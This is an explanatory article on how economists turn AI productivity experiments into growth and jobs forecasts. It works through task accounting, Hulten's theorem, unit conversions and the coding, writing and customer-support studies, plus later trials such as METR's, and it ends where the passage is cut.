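# How AI productivity experiments become economy-wide growth and jobs figures

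## How a timed task becomes a growth figure

Since 2023, economists, banks and AI companies have published many forecasts of how much artificial intelligence will add to economic growth. Most of them concern generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, and look about ten years ahead. They usually give the result as a change in productivity. The two common measures are labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, and total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all inputs, including labour and capital. A gain in TFP means more output from the same workers and machines. In *Miracle or Myth*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) put productivity growth across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, at 1 to 1.5 percent a year over the past decades.

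*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) cites forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly labour productivity growth, ranging from 0.12 percentage points, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 3.5 points, by the consultancy McKinsey. Yet the forecasters keep citing the same few experiments, in which researchers measured how people wrote, coded or answered customers with and without AI help. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses Acemoglu's formula and considers the same three experiments, but estimates 0.68 points of extra total factor productivity (TFP) growth a year, while Acemoglu estimates 0.07. Turning an experimental result into a growth rate requires several other numbers, and the forecasters differ mainly over those.

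### The chain of multiplication

Bontadini and colleagues call the usual method "task accounting". In the form that Aghion and Bunel write out, it has four factors:

TFP gain over ten years = exposed share of work × adoption share × cost saving per task × labour's share of costs

The exposed share is the fraction of the economy's work, measured by value, that AI could do or speed up substantially. The adoption share is the fraction of that exposed work in which people will use AI by the end of the period. Forecasters measure the adoption share differently. Aghion and Bunel use the fraction of exposed tasks where AI would pay for itself. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, project the share of firms that will use AI in their core business, which excludes firms that use it only occasionally, for example to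 draft an email. These measures can differ because a tool can pay for itself for years before most firms adopt it.

Only the cost saving per task comes from the experiments. Labour's share then scales it down, because wages are only part of what a task costs. Suppose a report costs £100 to produce, £60 of it in wages and £40 in office space, computers and software. If AI saves a fifth of the writer's time, the wage bill falls by £12 and the report costs 12 percent less.

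Filippucci and colleagues skip this last step in their 2025 brief. They reason that a worker who finishes sooner also frees the desk and the computer, so they count the whole time saving as a gain in TFP. By their method, the report becomes £20 cheaper. Which method is right depends on whether the firm uses the freed equipment. With a labour share of 60 percent, skipping the step makes the estimated gain two thirds larger.

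Some forecasters combine the four factors into fewer. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses two, the share of economic activity that AI affects and the cost savings from using it.

### How raters score exposure

Nobody can observe exposure directly, so somebody has to judge it. The most widely used judgements come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They started from O\*NET, a US database that describes 1,016 occupations through 19,265 tasks, and gave each task one of three marks:

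- No exposure: a language model would save little or no time, or would make the result worse.
- Direct exposure: a chatbot by itself could cut the time by at least half at equal quality, meaning that whoever receives the work would not notice or care.
- Exposure with added software: the chatbot alone would fall short, but software that someone could build on top of it would halve the time.

Human raters and an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, applied the scheme separately. The human raters were the authors and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They knew the models well but, as the authors concede, knew little about many of the occupations.

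For the chatbot alone, human raters marked 15 percent of tasks as exposed and GPT-4 marked 14 percent. With the added software, the shares rose to 47 and 56 percent. Giving the software-dependent tasks half weight produced 31 and 35 percent. A forecaster can therefore start from 15 percent or 56 percent using the same paper, nearly a fourfold difference. The paper's best-known estimate, that around 80 percent of US workers could see an effect, counts everyone with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed.

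The two sets of raters agree better on totals than on particular tasks. On direct exposure they gave the same answer 81 percent of the time, but they would have agreed on 75 percent by chance, since each marked only about one task in seven. The correlation between their marks was only 0.22. These numbers imply that GPT-4 also marked roughly a third of the tasks that people had marked as directly exposed. On the broadest measure, which includes the added software, the correlation was higher, at 0.65.

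Bontadini and colleagues point out that the broadest measure counts software nobody had yet written. They would rather treat such software as new investment, which has its own cost. The ratings can also understate what AI can do, because they describe the models of early 2023, and Filippucci and colleagues were still using them in 2025. Any task that AI has become able to do since then counts as zero.

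The cut-off also fits poorly with the later steps in the calculation. A task qualifies only if AI could halve the time it takes, but forecasters commonly assume a saving of 25 to 40 percent on the qualifying tasks, based on the experiments. A task that AI speeds up by 30 percent should count as unexposed under the scheme, though it would also add to output. Eloundou and colleagues called their threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and guessed that real savings would fall short of it. They did not predict when, or whether, employers would adopt the tools.

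### Hulten's theorem

What licenses the multiplication is a result named after the economist Charles Hulten. In words, a small productivity gain in one part of the economy raises total productivity by that gain times the part's share of GDP. If bookkeeping makes up 2 percent of GDP and becomes 10 percent more efficient, the economy as a whole gains 0.2 percent. As a formula:

$$\Delta \ln \mathrm{TFP} = \sum_i D_i \, \Delta \ln A_i$$

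Here $A_i$ is the productivity of part $i$ and $D_i$ is its weight, the value of its output divided by GDP. The logarithms express changes as proportions. *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, explains that the weight of a task done mainly by people is its share of all wages multiplied by labour's share of income. If every task that uses AI has the same saving and every other task has none, the sum simplifies to the four-factor chain.

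The theorem assumes competitive markets without distortions, so that prices reflect costs. It is also an approximation for small changes, and it is least reliable for very large savings, because it uses the weights from before the change. If AI makes a task 5 percent cheaper, the task's share of spending hardly moves, but if AI makes it 80 percent cheaper, the share may shrink a great deal. The steps AI does not speed up, the bottlenecks, would then make up most of the job's cost. The share can also grow if customers respond to the lower price by buying far more.

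The calculation also counts only existing tasks that become cheaper. Aghion and Bunel note that their estimate leaves out AI's possible help in producing new ideas, which could raise growth for much longer.

### Four pairs of quantities that readers confuse

A time saving is smaller than the gain in output per hour that goes with it. Someone who needs 40 percent less time per task does 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as many in an hour, a gain of 67 percent. The gap is slight for small savings and enormous for large ones:

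| Time saving | Change in logarithms | Extra output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 11% |
| 20% | 0.22 | 25% |
| 40% | 0.51 | 67% |
| 80% | 1.61 | 400% |

Forecasters enter task-level gains into their calculations differently. Aghion and Bunel enter a 40 percent gain as 0.40. Anthropic enters the logarithm, as Hulten's theorem strictly requires, which for an 80 percent time saving doubles the result compared with entering 0.80. The experiments also report gains in different units. Filippucci and colleagues (2025) list gains of 14 percent in customer service and 56 percent in coding side by side, but the first is an increase in cases resolved per hour and the second is a reduction in time, equivalent to a 127 percent gain in output per hour.

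Labour productivity and TFP differ by a factor of about 1.5 in the long run. When TFP rises, each machine yields more, so firms find it worth buying more of them, and the additional equipment raises output per hour again. If firms go on investing until capital has grown as much as output, and labour's share stays fixed, the arithmetic is simple:

Gain in labour productivity = gain in TFP ÷ labour's share of income

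A labour share of two thirds gives the conventional multiplier of 1.5, and a share of 60 percent gives 1.67. In *Miracle or Myth*, 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year become 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. Both ranges describe the same technology, but the second includes the investment, which takes time and which firms have to pay for.

Percent and percentage points mean different things when they describe a change in a growth rate. If productivity grows by 1.5 percent a year, adding 0.2 percentage points brings the rate to 1.7 percent, while raising it by 0.2 percent brings it to 1.503 percent.

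A level gain is a one-time rise in output, and dividing it by the number of years it takes to arrive gives the annual growth effect. The annual figure therefore depends on how many years are assumed. A 3 percent level gain adds about 0.3 points a year if it takes ten years and 0.6 if it takes five. Aghion and Bunel call the growth boost from adoption "transitory" because growth returns to its old rate once the whole economy uses AI, though output stays permanently higher.

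Acemoglu's forecast shows how much confusion these conversions can cause. The published version, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), gives an upper figure of 0.66 percent more TFP over ten years, or about 0.07 points per year. Dividing the annual figure by 0.57, the labour share he uses for exposed work, gives the 0.12 points of labour productivity that Bontadini and colleagues quote, which Filippucci and colleagues round to 0.1 in their 2025 brief. All four figures come from the same forecast. The first draft gave 0.71 instead of 0.66, and a Marginal Revolution blog post, also titled *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), warned readers that this was a ten-year total. The blogger added that 0.71 percentage points would have been a plausible estimate.

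### A worked example

Take an invented economy in which raters judge 30 percent of work, by value, to be exposed. Over ten years, people come to use AI in half of that, or 15 percent of all work. Where they use it, tasks need 20 percent less labour, so the economy as a whole could do its old work with 3 percent less. Labour accounts for 60 percent of costs:

0.30 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.018

TFP ends up 1.8 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Spread over the ten years, that adds about 0.18 percentage points to annual growth. Once firms have invested to match, labour productivity is 1.8 ÷ 0.6 = 3 percent higher, or 0.3 points a year, and the labour share has dropped out of the sum altogether. (The conventional multiplier of 1.5 would give 2.7 percent.)

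A second forecaster might put exposure at 50 percent, adoption at 80 percent and the saving at 40 percent for the same economy. Each input is at most double the earlier figure, but the TFP gain is 9.6 percent, more than five times as large. Very different inputs can also give the same result. In a footnote, Bontadini and colleagues approximate the 2024 OECD calculation with 30 percent exposure, 20 percent adoption, a 30 percent cost saving and no labour share, and they also get 0.18 points a year.

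The most serious mistake comes at the end, when a reader takes the 1.8 percent as yearly growth instead of the total gain after a decade. If the invented economy produces £1,000 billion a year, its output after a decade would be £18 billion a year higher than without AI. An extra 1.8 percent every year would compound to 19.5 percent, or £195 billion. After twenty years the mistaken reading gives 43 percent, while the gain in the example, with adoption complete and nothing else changed, is still 1.8 percent.

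## The coding, customer support and writing studies behind the figures

Most forecasters take the cost saving per task from some mix of three studies, which cover freelance programmers writing a small piece of software, professionals writing short documents, and support agents answering customers of a software company. Forecasters usually quote the results as 56, 40 and 14 percent. The first two numbers come from randomised experiments that each lasted one sitting. The 14 percent comes mainly from a company's gradual rollout of a new tool, and it measures the increase in issues resolved per hour rather than the time saved per task.

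### Coding: 95 freelancers and a toy web server

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer works. The experiment ran in May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release. The researchers recruited 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork. Most were aged 25 to 34 and came from India or Pakistan. Their median income was between $10,000 and $19,000 a year, and they had six years of coding experience on average. The researchers gave 45 of them, chosen at random, Copilot and a one-minute introductory video. The other 50 worked without Copilot but could search the web as usual.

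Every participant had to write a simple web server in JavaScript. The server only had to read a request as text and return the right reply, such as a file or an error code, without handling any network traffic. Participants started from a skeleton program and could see the twelve automatic tests their code had to pass. Their completion time was measured from when they opened the assignment until their code first passed all twelve. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for anything over two and a half hours.

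Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8 percent less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. These averages leave out people who never finished. Thirty-five people in each group completed both the task and the closing survey, so the comparison appears to rest on about 70 people. The 95 percent confidence interval for the time reduction, the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well, runs from 21 to 89 percent. That is equivalent to between 27 percent and about 800 percent more output per hour. Copilot clearly helped with this task, but the experiment is too small for a precise estimate of how much.

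The pay scale may also have widened the gap. After 150 minutes, taking longer did not reduce a participant's pay, and the control group's average was past that point, although the job advert had suggested about an hour. Four people, all without Copilot, took more than 300 minutes. Peng and colleagues report that the result holds when these four are excluded.

Less experienced programmers, those who coded for more hours a day and those aged 25 to 44 seemed to gain most, but the evidence for this is weak. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for such studies, sets a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new findings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect. The overall result meets the threshold with a p-value of 0.0017, but the three subgroup results miss it,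 with p-values between 0.017 and 0.063.

Peng and colleagues also asked participants to estimate the gain. Those who had used Copilot and the control group, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration, both guessed 35 percent on average. This is a reason to be careful with self-reported savings in general.

The researchers did not assess code quality beyond the twelve tests. They also point out that a standard exercise differs from large projects that many programmers work on together. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, every later study that extended the work to a broader group of programmers has found a smaller gain.

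### Writing: 453 professionals and ChatGPT

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment that two MIT economists, Noy and Zhang, ran in January and February 2023. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals through Prolific, an online survey platform. About two in five were managers, and the rest were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts and human resources staff. Each participant did two 20- to 30-minute writing tasks suited to their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email, and earned $10 plus up to $14 for the quality of their work.

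Between the two tasks, a randomly chosen half of the participants signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and learned that they could use it on the second task. The other half signed up for Overleaf, a document editor, so that both groups had to go through a sign-up. Noy and Zhang then compared how much each group's results changed between the tasks. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

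On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group took about 11 minutes less, a saving of 40 percent. Noy and Zhang state the confidence interval in standard deviations. Converted, it is roughly 8 to 14 minutes, or 30 to 52 percent, which is much narrower than in the coding experiment.

Average grades were about 4.5 with ChatGPT and 3.8 without, which Noy and Zhang report as an 18 percent rise in quality. The improvement was 0.45 standard deviations, but the percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the graders had used 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the same improvement would have been about 26 percent. Treating the 18 percent as extra output and adding it to the time saving would therefore be a mistake.

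About 80 percent of the ChatGPT group used it, as did 10 to 20 percent of the control group. The 40 percent is therefore the effect of being offered ChatGPT, and Noy and Zhang treat it as a lower bound on the effect of using it. A forecaster who multiplies the 40 percent by an adoption share discounts for non-users twice.

People who had done badly on the first task gained most. Their grades rose by one to two points and they saved about ten minutes. People who had done well kept their high grades and saved about as much time. The correlation between grades on the two tasks was 0.41 in the control group and 0.14 in the group with ChatGPT, so initial writing ability mattered much less with ChatGPT.

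The reason is that ChatGPT did most of the writing. A third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first answer unchanged. Those who edited were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text, and their editing did not improve their grades. When Noy and Zhang gave the graders raw ChatGPT output, it scored as well as the work of people who had used ChatGPT.

This was possible only because a short prompt could describe the whole task. The tasks called for clear, generic prose and did not require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. Noy and Zhang acknowledge this and expect the effect in the real economy to be "somewhat lower". Their follow-up survey also suggests a smaller effect at work. Two weeks later, 34 percent of the ChatGPT group had used it at work in the past week, against 18 percent of the control group, but users rated its usefulness at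 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.4 during the experiment. About a third of non-users said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked knowledge specific to their work.

### Customer support: a rollout at one company

The third study is the only one to observe people in their normal jobs. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large company that sells software to small businesses. Nearly nine in ten worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. The AI assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies and linked to relevant technical documents, and the agents could ignore it. Its developers had trained it further on customer chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

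Summaries often list this study as a randomised trial, but it was mainly a staggered rollout. The company introduced the assistant in stages, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the winter that followed, because only two people could train agents and the budget was limited. Managers decided who got it and when. By the end, 1,636 agents had used it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how each agent's results changed after getting the assistant with how results changed over the same months for agents who did not have it. The equation is:

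$$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta\,AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of issues that agent $i$ resolved per hour in month $t$. The term $\delta_t$ accounts for whatever affected everyone that month (such as tax season), $\alpha_i$ for lasting differences between agents, and $X_{it}$ for time in the job. $AI_{it}$ is 1 if the agent had the assistant and 0 otherwise, so $\beta$ is the effect of having it.

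The estimated gain depends heavily on the controls. Agents with the AI assistant resolved 2.5 issues an hour, almost 50 percent more than the 1.7 resolved by agents who never got it. But the agents who got it were already resolving 2.0 an hour beforehand. Controlling only for month and location gives an estimated gain of 24 percent. Comparing each agent's results before and after getting the assistant lowers it to 19 percent, and also controlling for time in the job lowers it to 15.2 percent, or 0.30 more issues an hour.

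A small randomised pilot ran in August 2020 with about 50 agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not identify its control group, so they compared the 22 agents who had received the assistant with all the agents who had not. They found a gain of 0.20 issues an hour, about 10 percent, with a wide margin of error. Even their analysis of the pilot is therefore not a randomised comparison.

The confidence interval for the main estimate is about 12 to 19 percent, but the choice of statistical method makes a larger difference. The standard estimator for staggered rollouts can be inaccurate when the effect changes over time or differs between early and late adopters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried four newer estimators designed for such rollouts and got gains of between 0.22 and 0.58 issues an hour, or 11 to 29 percent. They call these results similar, though the highest is more than twice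 the lowest. Some subcontractors did not consistently record whether agents had resolved the issue, so the headline figure uses only 12,295 of the 21,839 monthly records.

The productivity gain reported in the customer support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues changed slightly between versions. The 2023 working paper covered 5,179 agents and reported a gain of 14 percent, or 13.8 percent before rounding according to ITIF (2023), a US technology policy think tank. The 2024 text and the 2025 journal article cover 5,172 agents and report 15 percent. Forecasts made in 2023 and 2024 generally use the older figure.

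Weaker and newer agents gained most. The lowest-ranked fifth resolved 36 percent more issues an hour, while the top fifth showed no significant change. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The assistant probably passed on the habits of the best agents, who therefore had little to learn from it. The best agents' customer satisfaction and share of issues resolved fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found a similar split, with customer ratings rising for the weakest agents and falling for the strongest.

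### The tools and the authors

All three studies tested tools that are now old. GPT-3 dates from 2020. When Peng and colleagues tested Copilot in 2022, it ran on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and GPT-3.5 was current in early 2023. Noy and Zhang already noted that newer versions of ChatGPT were more accurate and that some could look things up online. The savings on these tasks might well be larger today, though a better model would not make the tasks more typical of people's work.

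The coding study's researchers had the most direct commercial interest. One worked at Microsoft, two at its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot, and the fourth at MIT. Their study found the largest effect, with the widest margin of error. Noy and Zhang declared no competing interests. They were funded by MIT's economics department, the US National Science Foundation and Emergent Ventures, a grant programme at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worked with the company that made the customer support assistant and had support from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs. Raymond later joined Microsoft as a postdoctoral researcher.

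### The three results in one unit

Peng and colleagues, like forecasters, mix time savings with gains in output per hour. They call their result a "55.8% increase in productivity", but 55.8 percent is the reduction in time, and output per hour rose by 126 percent. They also write "55.8% faster", which *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) repeats in a study of Copilot's economic effects. That phrase is ambiguous because it could also mean that speed rose by 55.8 percent, which would reduce the time by only 36 percent.

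| Study | Time saving | Extra output per hour | Change in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (Peng and colleagues) | 55.8% | 126% | 0.82 |
| Writing (Noy and Zhang) | 40% | 67% | 0.51 |
| Support, 2023 version (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 12.3% | 14% | 0.13 |
| Support, 2024 version (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 13.2% | 15.2% | 0.14 |

In the customer support study, the time saving is the reduction in working time per resolved issue. The average chat got only about 9 percent shorter, and most of the remaining gain came from agents handling more chats at once.

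Aghion and Bunel explain that Acemoglu leaves out the coding study because its task is so narrow. He averages the writing and customer support results, 40 and 14 percent, to get 27 percent. If both are stated as output per hour, the writing result becomes 67 percent and the average rises to about 40 percent.

The four-factor chain uses 27 percent as a saving in labour cost. That is nearly right, because the two time savings average 26 percent. As a gain in output per hour, 27 percent is far too low. Under the strict form of Hulten's theorem, the right figure would be the average of the logarithms, 0.32, which would raise the final estimate by almost a fifth.

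The 40 percent figure also depends on how people use the time AI saves. Suppose someone spends five hours writing and five hours on support. With AI, the same work takes 3 hours and 4.4 hours, a time saving of 26 percent, or 35 percent more output per hour. To reach 40 percent, the person must keep spending five hours on each and produce 67 percent more writing and 14 percent more support, regardless of whether there is demand for that much more writing.

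### What none of the studies measured

External validity is how far a result holds for other people, tasks, tools and workplaces. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single study as evidence only about "a specific configuration". Forecasters have to generalize much further than that, and several of the quantities they need are missing from all three studies.

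None of the three studies covers a whole job. The coding and writing experiments each lasted one sitting. The support study covers months of real work, but its hourly figures include only the periods when agents were assigned to chats. If a programmer spends a third of the week writing code like the toy server in the coding experiment, a 55.8 percent saving on that part frees less than a fifth of the week. Peng and colleagues mention that Americans in computer and mathematical jobs earned $464.8 billion in 2021, roughly 2 percent of GDP, and that applying their result to all of them would imply large savings. That holds only if most of the work in those jobs resembles the exercise.

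The studies also don't measure demand for the extra output. Noy and Zhang suggest that cheaper programming might lead customers to buy far more of it, while demand for advertising may be limited. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the software company could handle the same number of issues with 12 percent fewer hours of work, but quicker and better help might instead encourage more customers to get in touch. The study's data cannot show which would happen.

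The customer support study also leaves open whether the assistant led to job losses, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not observe wages, total hiring or the skills of new recruits. Agents in their first six months were less likely to leave if they had the assistant, by about 10 percentage points from a base of 25 percent. The researchers treat that result with caution, since the company may have given the assistant to people it expected to stay. The result also covers only departures, and a company can employ fewer people by hiring less.

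The support study has some evidence that agents learned from using the assistant. When technical faults took it offline, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The estimates are noisy, though, and the study follows agents for only about five months after they got the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also worry that, in the longer term, if the best agents come to rely on its suggestions, they may produce fewer of the original answers used to train later versions.

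Finally, the studies do not measure the price of the output or of the AI. The four-factor chain requires a cost saving, and a tool that saves time also costs money. At the software company, the assistant was expensive enough that managers stopped adding agents once they reached the number in the contract. Peng and colleagues asked programmers what they would pay for Copilot. Those who had used it said $27 a month on average, and those who had not said $17. None of the three headline figures is net of the tool's cost.

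## Whether the measured gains hold in ordinary work

A forecaster who enters 27 percent into the four-factor chain assumes that gains among support agents at one software company and writers in an online experiment will carry over to tax returns, legal contracts and hospital records. The results have external validity if similar gains appear among other people, on other tasks, with newer tools, and in whole jobs instead of single tasks. Researchers have tested all four conditions since 2023, mostly on programmers, who took up AI early and whose work leaves detailed records.

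### Other people

The original 2023 coding experiment had 95 freelancers. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Each company gave a random subset of its developers access to GitHub Copilot, and everyone carried on with their normal work. The researchers could follow developers for up to fourteen months, according to their earlier slides, *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). MIT's business school reports that the companies designed and ran the trials and the academics analysed the data. Two of the 2026 paper's six authors worked at Microsoft, and two had also worked on the 2023 experiment.

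Developers using Copilot completed 26 percent more pull requests, the study's main measure. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check and add to the product. If working hours stayed the same, each pull request took 21 percent less time, compared with a 56 percent reduction in the coding experiment. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase in pull requests runs from about 6 to 46 percent. The p-value is about 0.011, above the 0.005 threshold that the coding experiment met. The evidence of an effect is weaker even though this study had nearly 5,000 developers and the coding experiment had 95 freelancers, because ordinary work varies much more than the toy server that all the freelancers wrote.

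The result also depends on what is measured. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas's regularly updated review of the research, lists two other measures from the same trials. Commits, the batches of changes that programmers save, rose by 14 percent. Builds, which turn source code into a program that runs, rose by 38 percent, but the share that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points. Developers may have guessed more and checked by running the code. The 26 percent, unlike the writing experiment's 40 percent, estimates the effect of using the tool, so a forecaster can multiply it directly by an adoption share.

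Less experienced developers gained more, as the weaker writers and support agents had. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, looked for the same pattern across education levels. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem in a reply to a fictional boss, and gave a randomly chosen group an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among the less educated and 0.83 among the more educated, closing about three quarters of the gap between them. Because the scores measure quality, a forecaster cannot convert them into a time saving.

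Other studies found the opposite. In an experiment at Google, AI tools cut the time per task by 21 percent, and Imas notes that the more experienced developers gained more. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) analyses more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. It attributes 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States to AI and estimates that this raised developers' code contributions by only 3.6 percent, with the benefits going to experienced developers. Imas also describes a five-month experiment in Kenya that gave some of 640 small-business owners a GPT-4 adviser. Average revenue and profit did not change significantly. Owners who had been doing well improved by about 15 percent, while those who had been doing badly declined by 8 to 10 percent.

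Weaker workers probably gained most from the writing and support tools because they could pass on the answers unchanged. AI-generated business advice, or code for a large program, helps only someone who can tell when it is wrong. Forecasters therefore cannot assume that novices will gain most in every kind of work.

### Other tasks

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. Imas reports that on tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with AI completed 12.2 percent more tasks, finished 25.1 percent faster and produced work that graders rated 40 percent higher. Cruces and colleagues report that consultants who had performed worse beforehand improved by 43 percent and the others by 17 percent. On a task beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI did 19 percentage points worse than those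 without it, apparently because they trusted wrong answers that sounded confident.

The four-factor chain leaves out this second result. It counts the gain on tasks outside the exposed share as zero, as if people always knew not to use AI for them. When people misjudge and use it anyway, the work gets worse, and that loss should be subtracted from the total.

A 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that AI slowed experienced developers on ordinary programming tasks. The 16 developers supplied 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks with AI took 19 percent longer, so output per hour was 16 percent lower. A later update, METR (2026), gives a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent for the increase in time.

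The developers had expected AI to speed them up by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had sped them up by 20 percent. The freelancers in the 2023 coding experiment made the opposite mistake, estimating a saving of 35 percent when the measured saving was 56 percent. Self-reports can err in either direction, so a standard discount would not correct them.

The trial had only sixteen participants, and their work was probably hard for an AI assistant to speed up, because they had little to look up and knew the code better than the AI did. Willison, a programmer who wrote about the trial on his blog, notes that their experience with such tools also varied. A larger study of one company supports the explanation that the age of the code matters. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that AI adoption raised pull requests by 44 percent in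 projects created since 2022. In older projects, the estimate was 12 percent and not statistically significant.

Large gains do occur in difficult work. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support made 44 percent fewer readings of breast scans than under the standard system of two readings per scan, and found 338 cancers compared with 262. The AI analyses images and does not write text, so forecasts based on generative AI usually leave such cases out.

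### Newer tools

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Many of the developers now used agents, AI tools that edit files, run code and correct their own mistakes. The table converts METR's results into output per hour.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Change in output per hour |
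|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | −16% |
| Ten of the originals, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | +22% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | +4% |

Both newer estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the change. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to decline. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. Some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while they waited, which made their time records unreliable.

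The missing tasks are likely to be the ones where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would save 60 percent of the time on three and 10 percent on the other seven. The average saving is 25 percent, but if the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving is 10 percent. METR therefore thinks its new estimates are probably a lower bound.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, avoided the problem of refusals by using records of developers' ordinary work. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, with Microsoft's data on which tools each developer used. After adopting autocomplete, the early form of Copilot, developers made about 40 percent more commits. Agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and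 agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent.

Developers who adopt a tool may be entering a busy period. To allow for this, Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because, by the time of adoption, many apparent non-users were using AI in ways that left no public trace. They also ran the same analysis on two coding tools without AI and found very small effects. However, developers still chose for themselves whether to adopt, and the study covers only public projects.

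### From finished tasks to finished products

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

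AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues compare each developer with coworkers in the same month and attribute a gain of about 46 percent to the developer's own adoption and use of AI. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026 and may have come from better models, automatic code reviewers, or something unrelated to AI. The effect of AI is therefore a factor of between about 1.5 and 2.09. Two stricter statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14 and 18 percent, and the second estimate is not statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

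The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which is evidence against people splitting their work into more pieces to meet the public target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Even so, the researchers call their estimates an upper bound for the industry, because the company paid for AI tools without limits and had many new projects.

Code review became the bottleneck because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many. In response, the company let AI do much of the checking. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent. AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to approval. The share of changes that developers later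 reversed did not rise, but that measure is coarse and misses faults that take a long time to surface.

The company's monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, when it came to roughly $19 for each pull request.

Demirer and colleagues followed the gains further, from lines of code to finished software. Their table of results for developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool runs from the smallest unit of work to the largest:

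| Measure | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A release is a packaged version of the software that people can install. Developers wrote about 17 times as much code and issued 30 percent more releases. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that the parts work together and judge when the result is ready. Demirer and colleagues model each step as a combination of the previous step's output and human effort. If the previous step produces $A$ times as much and human effort stays the same, output changes by the factor

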